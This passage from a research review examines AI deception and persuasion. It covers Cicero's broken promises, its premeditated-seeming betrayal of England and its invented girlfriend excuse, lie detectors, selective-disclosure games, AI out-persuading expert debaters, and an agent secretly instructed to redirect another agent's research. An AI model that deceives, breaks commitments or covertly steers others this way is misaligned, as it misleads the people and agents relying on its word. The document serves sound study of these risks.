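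One of the filters did look one step ahead in the conversation. For each candidate message, it predicted how the players would react and rejected the message if their reactions would make Cicero's intended moves less valuable. This was meant to stop Cicero from telling an enemy which territory it was about to attack. In a test, another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent.

### Forty games against people

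Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The researchers did not tell opponents which games included an AI, and no one gave any sign of noticing in their messages during play. One player mentioned a suspicion after a game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each round, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

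These results show that the whole system played well, but not how much its messages contributed, because no version of Cicero without messages or with a weaker planner played in the league.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" by giving the language model the moves that Cicero intended to make in the current round.

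To train Cicero's language model, the researchers labelled millions of human messages with the moves each message implied. They could not rely on the moves players went on to make, because players lie and change their plans. Instead, they trained a labelling model on conversations that appeared truthful and used it to infer what an honest sender of each message would do. The language model learned from these labels to put an intent into words. Cicero's honesty depended on the planner supplying a true intent, and the same language model could presumably have written convincing lies if given a false one.

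In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

They also found that Cicero broke agreements. It arranged a demilitarised zone with England, then soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and later explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

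Meta's team explained broken agreements on Reddit, where its account MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Cicero's plans could change easily because it recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version at the end of the round. Suppose Cicero plans to stay out of the English Channel and tells England so. Germany then offers to support an attack on England, the planner now rates attacking higher, and Cicero invades. The promise was true when Cicero made it, but nothing required Cicero to tell England that the plan had changed.

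The planner gave some weight to Cicero's earlier statements, though very little. It chose the move *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

with λ set to 0.003. Suppose the imitation model, having read the conversation, gives the promised move a probability of 90% and an attack 1%. The second term then favours the promised move by 0.003 × ln(90) ≈ 0.0135. If u is on the same scale as the game scores, Cicero would break its promise for an expected gain of about 1.4 percentage points.

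A promise broken in this way is not a long-range lie, because Cicero had no plan to break it. But England is still left with a false belief that Cicero could have corrected, so its silence afterwards may count as deception.

The North Sea case is harder to explain because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero therefore cannot have changed its mind. They call this premeditated deception and write that Cicero never intended to keep its commitment. The order of the messages rules out the simplest version of Meta's explanation, but Cicero's design allows at least three others.

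One possible explanation is that the promise concerned a later round. The planner supplied intents only for the current round, and a model that imitates people supplied them for future rounds, so Cicero may have promised what a friendly human player would have promised, without any plan behind it. Another possibility is that the language model contradicted its intent and a filter missed the error. Or the filter that predicted players' reactions may have let the reassuring message through because it predicted that England would then leave itself exposed, while rejecting more candid messages. In that case, Cicero would have selected a misleading message for its effect, but looked only one round ahead.

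Cicero's record of its intents when it wrote to England could help distinguish these explanations, but Park and colleagues base their argument on the transcript. England formed a false belief that helped Cicero, so the case fits their definition of deception, which requires a pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and does not depend on what an AI system believes or wants. The transcript alone does not establish the stronger claim that the deception was "premeditated". A lie may need little planning, as the one about the girlfriend shows. Intents contained only moves, so the planner could not have chosen that excuse, and the language model probably imitated something human players write.

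### Winning without persuading

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its communication. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves had the highest estimated gain, 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 for playing as France instead of Russia.

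Copies of Cicero may not respond to words as people do, so the researchers also ran 24 games with people. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero controlled the other countries. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance.

Before each negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning. Cicero's plans were available from its intents. A program then extracted proposals and promises from the messages and compared them with the final orders. The researchers counted persuasion when a player dropped an earlier plan and made a move that someone had suggested, and a broken commitment when a player promised a move and did not make it.

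| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero attempted persuasion in a similar share of their messages, about 8%, but people were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. People also broke their commitments more often than Cicero did. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won through strategy and had not mastered communication.

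The persuasion gap may partly reflect distrust of machines. Unlike Meta's opponents, these players knew AI agents were playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which countries Cicero controlled. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, even though Cicero broke fewer commitments. Players who had decided an ally was a bot may have been less willing to follow its suggestions, even when it argued well.

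The figures for broken commitments are rough. Only 51% of the cases the program flagged were real broken commitments, and even those could be honest changes of mind. The program also looked back only one message, so it could miss a deception prepared over a long conversation. This limits what the study can show about long-horizon manipulation by people or Cicero.

The study has data on lies in the strict sense only for people, who labelled their own messages as they sent them, because Cicero could not report which of its messages were lies. People marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 messages to other people as lies. The paper divides both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Divided instead by the number of messages people sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero at a higher rate than to each other.

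Diplodocus, another of Meta's agents, plays a version of Diplomacy without conversation and can still do well through moves alone. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus entered one of his home centres early on, which people would often treat as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra also credits Cicero with learning to exploit the negotiation phase, so not all experts dismiss Cicero's communication.

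### Spotting a lie in a single message

Human players are poor at spotting lies. In the 24 games with Cicero, people marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had labelled only five of these as lies. Senders labelled 45 messages as lies in total, so people caught 11% of the lies and wrongly marked 7% of the other messages.

Much of the research on automatic lie detection uses data from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which collected 12 games between people. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The senders' labels are valuable because an observer who sees only a promise and a later attack cannot tell a lie from a change of plan. Lies are rare in this data, as the later detection paper *PU-Lie* (2025) points out. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%.

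Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector for offers that are too good to be true. It extracts the proposed moves from a message, then uses Cicero's value function to compare what would happen if each player did or did not go along with the proposal. Suppose Austria offers to help Italy if Italy moves its army. The detector calculates three quantities:

- **Bait** is what Italy would gain by accepting an honest offer. If its position is worth 7 when it accepts and Austria keeps its word, and 5 when it follows its own plan instead, the bait is 2.
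- **Switch** is what Italy would lose if Austria broke its word after Italy had accepted. If Italy's position would then be worth only 3, the switch is 7 − 3 = 4.
- **Edge** is what Austria, if it intends to attack, would gain from Italy's acceptance. If the attack leaves Austria with 8 when Italy accepts and 6 when it does not, the edge is 2.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that received the message, a summary of the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves. They also tested an older neural network from Peskov and colleagues that uses earlier messages and the players' relative strength. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies.

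| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bait, switch and edge, with wording | 24% | 95% |
| Llama, asked directly whether the message is deceptive | 55% | 10% |
| Llama, comparing promised and predicted moves | 7% | 15% |
| Older network with earlier messages | 17% | 26% |

The new detector caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. Llama had higher recall, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 45.5% of the lies.

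Information about the game seems to have helped most when the detector could calculate how a proposal would affect each player. Llama also had information about the board, but it often treated a difference between the promised and predicted moves as a sign of deception. An honest player may have several reasonable moves, so such a difference can occur without deception. The experiment does not show exactly how much the calculation contributed, because it did not include the same network without those three numbers.

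The detector's main weakness is that many lies contain no explicit moves for it to evaluate, which was true of 41 of the 61 lies it missed. One lie in the data begins "We're friends, right?", the sort of message a player might use to build false trust before a betrayal. When the researchers hand-corrected the moves their software had extracted, recall rose only to 30%.

The detector also flagged 1.4% of messages in Meta's much larger collection of games. Human reviewers confirmed 73% of these flags by comparing senders' promises with their later actions. Since this collection has no labels from the senders, some of the confirmed cases may be changes of plan.

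### Signs of betrayal over several rounds

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied whole friendships instead of single messages. They used 145,000 messages from 249 online games between people. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other over at least three rounds. The researchers matched friendships that ended in betrayal with friendships of similar length that lasted, and examined only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim was still helping the future betrayer.

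Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. A statistical model that used such cues could tell with 57% accuracy whether a round came from a friendship that would end in betrayal, compared with 52% by chance. The signal is real but very weak, and the victims had missed it. Comparing them with the model is a little unfair, though, because the researchers had selected cases in which the victim was still cooperating.

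Some signs appeared only as changes over time. Betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims overall, but they became less polite as the betrayal approached, while their victims became more polite. Victims who made more requests and talked more about future plans were also at greater risk. A detector that scored each message separately would miss these shifts, because a polite message can be a good or bad sign depending on how politely each player usually writes.

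Even with this information, predicting the moment of betrayal was difficult. The researchers trained a model to recognise the round just before the last friendly act. Such rounds made up 14% of the total. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every round. Some of the false alarms may still have been useful, as 39% came within two rounds of the last friendly act.

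These patterns do not show that the betrayers had planned their attacks far in advance. Niculae and colleagues suggest that politeness could be part of a planned deception, but also that rude or demanding messages could make an alliance less attractive and end it sooner. The cues also come from people, so an AI agent might not become more cheerful or less polite before a betrayal, particularly if, like Cicero, it chooses its moves separately from its words.

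### General language models at the board

Cicero needed training on tens of thousands of human games. In early 2025, most general language models struggled to play Diplomacy at all. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal single-player version.

Later that year, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, got much smaller models to play complete games with negotiation by giving them a clearer written description of the board. Each model they compared played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, slightly ahead of Kimi-K2. The two were close when players could negotiate, but o3 was clearly better when they could not. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would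 mean that negotiation held it back.

They also counted broken promises in eight games for each of four models. GPT-4o identified the promises and checked them against the next set of orders. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The roughly 1% for people and Cicero is a share of all messages, so it is not comparable with these rates.

Some of the models' broken promises were probably mistakes rather than betrayals. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, which a player can often keep by doing nothing, but 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit. Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as an emerging understanding of strategic costs. But they also report that the models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong, and their count of broken promises includes failures to act.

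In a separate experiment, one model had a single round of negotiations to improve its relations with six hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. An attempt succeeded if the target stopped classing the persuader as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to empathy and fairness, but lies succeeded only 11% of the time. The experiment did not test whether persuaded targets then behaved differently on the board, or whether people would respond the same way.

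Duffy and colleagues write that their models timed betrayals in sophisticated ways and planned for the long term. Their promise counts cannot establish this, because the researchers compared each promise only with the orders that immediately followed. If a model kept its word for five rounds to set up an attack in the sixth, the count would include five kept promises. Each model also kept a private strategic diary, which might reveal such a plan, but the researchers did not use the diaries to judge whether a promise was sincere.

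## Does private reasoning before each message make it more persuasive

Many language models now reason before they reply, which could make them more persuasive in two ways. The reasoning might improve the message, or it might persuade the target directly if the target can read it. An agent with a manipulative plan would presumably hide its reasoning, so only the first effect bears directly on the concern about planning. Experiments often mix the two effects, and the results are very different when they are separated.

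### Reasoning that the target can read

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models persuade one another. In the main test, the target model had already answered a multiple-choice exam question correctly. The persuader then sent it a single message arguing for a particular wrong answer. The target switched to that answer 21 percentage points more often on average when the message also included the persuader's reasoning.

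The researchers then took one persuader, Hunyuan-7B, and one target, Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced the reasoning with other text.

| Text sent along with the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random word fragments | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated over and over | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

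The padding, the random fragments and the repeated conclusion were each exactly as long as the reasoning they replaced. Padding alone raised success by 16 points, compared with 19.5 for real reasoning, so most of the gain could have come from length. More padding also worked better, with a success rate of 47% at 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and 68% at 1,000.

Content still made a difference. Stating the conclusion just once, in the middle of padding, raised success to about 74%. The other model's reasoning made the message less persuasive than no reasoning did, perhaps because it conflicted with the argument.

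People respond to visible reasoning, though a page of random word fragments probably wouldn't convince them. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict which job candidates an employer would hire. Participants made a first guess, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. In half the rounds, they also knew how well the candidate's personality suited the job, and they knew the AI didn't have this information.

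In those rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% if they also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% if they saw a longer version. The extra length made no significant difference, unlike with the models. The AI had reasoned in all three conditions, so the experiment tests the effect of displaying reasoning, not whether reasoning improves the advice. People who saw the reasoning also relied less on what they knew about the candidate's personality.

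Visible reasoning does little to protect people who overlook its flaws. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning contained errors. A monitor reading private reasoning for signs of a plan has a different task from a target deciding whether to believe an answer.

### Switching hidden reasoning on and off

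Zhao and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in three of their persuaders. When the target did not see the reasoning, switching it on lowered the success rate of Gemini-2.5-Flash by 8.7 points and that of Qwen3-32B by 2.4, and raised Hunyuan's by 1.7. The researchers suspect that reasoning sometimes led a persuader to write contradictory messages. That would make sense in this task, because careful reasoning about an exam question may show that the answer the model is arguing for is wrong.

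Turning on reasoning in the target also helped it resist, lowering the persuader's success rate by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible.

In the ordinary chats that Chen, Lin and colleagues simulated, switching on reasoning barely raised donations but clearly improved the prices buyers negotiated. Reasoning may help more with working out what to offer than with making an appeal more moving.

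What the model reasons about seems to matter too. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) built 1,000 simulated people whose opinions rest on particular experiences. For example, two of them might dislike camping, one because their tent leaked and the other because they had to do all the shopping and cooking, so a better tent would answer only the first objection.

The researchers had the same DeepSeek model either reply directly or plan privately first. It persuaded 19.5% of the simulated people when it replied directly, 21.5% when it planned around what the target seemed to believe and want, and 37.4% when it kept estimating the target's current position and adjusted its arguments. The three methods ranked in the same order when two other models simulated the people, although with one of them, Qwen3.6-35B, even the best method persuaded only 10%.

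This is fairly direct evidence that a private planning step can help. But the planning methods included instructions about what to track, so the gains do not show what unguided reasoning would achieve. The experiment also did not vary how many future turns the model considered.

Reasoning does not always help a model understand its target. *PerSo* (2026) tested how well Qwen-3.5 models recognise people's emotions, beliefs and intentions in persuasive conversations. Reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy on emotions from 41% to 49%. It also improved a smaller model's accuracy on emotions, but lowered its accuracy on intentions from 74% to 67%.

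No published experiment appears to have compared how persuasive the same model is to people with and without hidden reasoning. Simulated targets are a poor substitute for people, since a target that changes its answer because of padding is not reacting as a person would.

### A game of selective disclosure

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can plan using theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. This means first finding out what someone believes and wants, then using that to change what the person does.

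In the game MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal and can withhold information but cannot make false statements.

Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It counts an improvement as +1, a decline as −1 and an effect it doesn't know as 0. Asterisks mark the four effects it doesn't know at the start.

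| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Value at the start | Value after two disclosures | Value with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wants A, but the target initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals only that A speeds up development, A and C are tied and the target stays with C. The persuader must also reveal that C reduces safety. If it then reveals both of B's advantages, the target chooses B.

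To win, the persuader has to make two true statements and avoid mentioning the proposal that would suit the target best. Maria's assistant used the same kind of selective truth when it left out the limit of the deposit guarantee. However, the target does end up with something better than its first choice.

The game has two versions. In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, so it can win with a single well-chosen message. In the "hidden" version, it has to ask the target about these first, which requires a plan of at least two steps.

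The researchers also calculated how often a persuader would win by revealing facts at random. They treated two of the nine facts as necessary, two as ruinous and five as irrelevant. If the persuader makes *n* random disclosures, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then disclosing both necessary ones. Six disclosures give the best odds, 0.22 × 0.34 ≈ 7.5%. The researchers rounded this up to 10% and used that as the chance level.

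### People asked questions, and models did not

In the 2025 experiment, the target was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

The 124 human persuaders won 29% of games in the hidden version and 22% in the revealed version. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% in the revealed version but did not do significantly better than chance in the hidden version.

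People also benefited more from additional turns. In the hidden version, none of them had won after one turn, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about equally well whether they sent one message or several. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. Once it had revealed too much, the target settled on the wrong proposal and further messages could not help.

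Extra turns therefore don't help an agent that doesn't use them to learn about its target. The researchers confirmed that this was the problem by changing the task. When o1-preview had to choose at each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of 20 games. It won 60% after seeing an example of a successful game. Models without extended reasoning also asked more questions in these versions but didn't win more often.

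Reasoning seems to have helped once the models had the information they needed. In the revealed version, DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. But this compares different models, and the researchers prompted all of them to think through each message first, so it shows a likely benefit of training models to reason at length without isolating the effect of private reasoning.

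### From a rational program to real people

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's newer model o3, then replaced the program with human targets. In the second experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the third, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won.

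| Target | Version | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to find out what the target knew and valued. It beat the human persuaders in all four comparisons with human targets, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed versions. The samples were small, and the 94% comes from 18 games. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the games with human targets because the target's first choice did not match the target's own values.

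In the hidden versions with human targets, the model asked about the target's knowledge or values less than once per game. Instead, it revealed many facts, an average of 4.4 with role-playing targets, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders.

To see why this worked on people, the researchers calculated how the program would have responded to the same conversations. In the hidden version, o3 won 51% of games with role-playing targets, but the same disclosures would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games.

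The role-playing targets almost never chose an option that was worse for them than the program's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so the results do not mean that o3 tricked people into bad choices. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, but people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. People also volunteered information that the program would have given only if asked. Targets with their own values could change their priorities too. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

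These results weaken the argument that a model must work out what people think and plan around it to persuade them, since o3 could persuade people without showing that ability. But the results don't show that planning is useless. A persuader that asked the right questions and also supplied plenty of facts might do better still, particularly with a sceptical target who volunteers nothing.

The failure may also be out of date, because newer models have replaced all those tested in MindGames. There appears to be no published retest with a newer one. The closest test is in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), where models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For instance, to make Anne believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, a model could let her see the clock there, send her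 out and then move it.

GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It can evidently plan several actions to produce a belief, including a false one, although all the models were worse at producing false beliefs than true ones. The test involved no conversation, and the characters did only what the model told them to do, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would ask a reluctant target the right questions.

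### The advantage of saying more

The strongest evidence on how AI systems persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

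The human persuaders received cash prizes and, in most groups, time to prepare. One group consisted of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another had 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and researched them in advance. The AI was more persuasive than every human group.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
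|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters spent about eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

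The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words at the debaters' speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This points to quantity of information because, under the limit, the AI could still choose its arguments, adapt to replies and steer the conversation over as many turns as before. If it had been winning through better strategy, it should have kept some of its lead. Instead, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead disappeared.

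Other findings also fit this explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasive effect. People also rated the limited AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was.

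The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the evidence for length and speed, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the limited AI but did not randomly vary the number of claims. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections, and short ones leave less room to carry out a strategy.

The AI was also following instructions to supply information. The researchers chose this approach because it had worked best of the eight strategies tested on UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They did not test an AI instructed to plan several turns ahead, so a good long-range strategy might still make it more persuasive.

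An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), suggested that models may persuade by expressing more conviction than people do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this and found that their AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead over them.

They did not switch private reasoning on and off either. But an AI that replies in under a second has little time to reason, so it probably beat the debaters without much private reasoning. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer versions have since replaced. The newer models might be more persuasive for other reasons, but the result already shows that an AI can beat expert persuaders mainly by saying more.

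Making many claims can mislead people even without a hidden plan. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either the AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

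Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

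## Small pushes over a long conversation or many weeks

Many small pushes can change someone's mind only if their effects add up. Researchers have compared conversations to single messages, tracked beliefs from turn to turn, and run an eight-week study of a chatbot with a hidden aim. None of them varied how far ahead the agent planned.

### A conversation against a single message

Talking to an AI can change people's minds more than reading one message from it. In two experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message, while others had a conversation with the model that wrote it. The conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. On a 100-point scale, conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points (41%) more than its messages did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6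 points (52%). These figures imply shifts of about 7 points for a message and 10 for a conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the exchange itself. Seven turns have room for far more than 200 words, and each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A fairer test would compare the conversation with a single message containing as much information.

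The same researchers also tested something close to planning. They trained a scoring model on about 56,000 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles lookahead, but it uses a learned estimate instead of simulating how the conversation would continue. The method made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but commercial models only 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' candidates were too similar to offer much choice. The experiment cannot show whether the scoring model favoured replies that would help persuade later in the conversation or replies that were convincing immediately.

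Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from interaction. They ran two experiments with about 3,700 people in the United States, one on immigration and one on teaching in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

- a general message
- a message tailored to the person
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
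- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique that helps people find their own reasons to change

The interview was often the weakest of the four, although the researchers had expected it to work best. The other three shifted opinions by similar amounts. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The interview had as many turns as the direct argument but supplied no new information, so more turns may do little unless the persuader uses them to make its case.

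The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. If conversation had raised their effects by 41% to 52%, as it did in the British experiments, the gain would have been 1 to 2 points, which they could easily have missed.

### How beliefs move from turn to turn

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions only before and after a conversation, so they cannot show whether opinions shifted in many small steps or one large one. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against people's initial views of claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", usually over four turns. People rated their belief in the claim from 0 to 100 after each of GPT-5's messages.

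The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort 84 of these belief records into two groups. The 44 people in one group shifted by about 4 points on average. The other 40 shifted by an average of 44 points. They moved a long way early on, then moved partly back and settled. The average for all 84 people would be about 23 points, which describes neither group well.

This looks more like a quick change of mind than a slow build-up of small ones. But GPT-5 argued openly from its first message and had no reason to spread out its case, and four turns leave little room for gradual change. Moore and colleagues also warn that repeatedly asking people the same question may encourage them to settle on an answer. They call their findings provisional because the sample was small.

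### Longer simulated conversations

Researchers can extend conversations cheaply if a language model plays the target, but such targets may not respond as people do. Moore and colleagues tested this by comparing five leading language models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The naive persuader ranked first or second of the six against two kinds of language-model target, but last against a third kind of target, which kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by fixed rules.

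*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuaders benefit from more turns. Five models debated characters played by DeepSeek-v3.2, whose personality profiles the persuaders could not see. Each side spoke six times, and DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the conversation after every exchange. Stronger models kept gaining over the six exchanges, while weaker ones levelled off earlier. Smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments.

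Han and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at building up a case over a long conversation. In MindGames, by contrast, extra turns barely helped models because they rarely asked questions. But in Ψ-Bench, a language model scores how far another copy of itself has been persuaded. In a small check, five people held 50 conversations with one persuader, and the researchers repeated these with simulated versions of the same people. The scores for persuasive effect in the real and simulated conversations had a correlation of only 0.45.

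In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions between two AI agents that worked on related problems and shared a forum. One agent had secret instructions to make the other abandon its research direction. It could influence the other only through forum posts and was not allowed to invent facts. The instructions suggested tactics such as presenting a new direction as a natural next step and repeating the same account across posts.

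The researchers ran a pilot to decide how long the interaction should last. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect GPT-5.4-mini. Each turn was a whole work session in which an agent could run tests and read or write posts.

| Turns in total | Runs | Redirected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| 16 | 207 | 64% | 57% to 70% |
| 32 | 3 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| 64 | 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |

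The increase from 8 to 16 turns is probably real. Ordinary drift does not explain the result at 16 turns, because the second agent changed direction in only 4% of runs when the first had no secret aim. There were only three runs each at 32 and 64 turns, too few to show whether influence kept growing. The pilot tested only one pair of models and does not show whether the first agent planned its posts in advance.

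### When repetition wears off

Repeated attempts can also make people more resistant. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people answered ten quiz questions while chatting with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the chat partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

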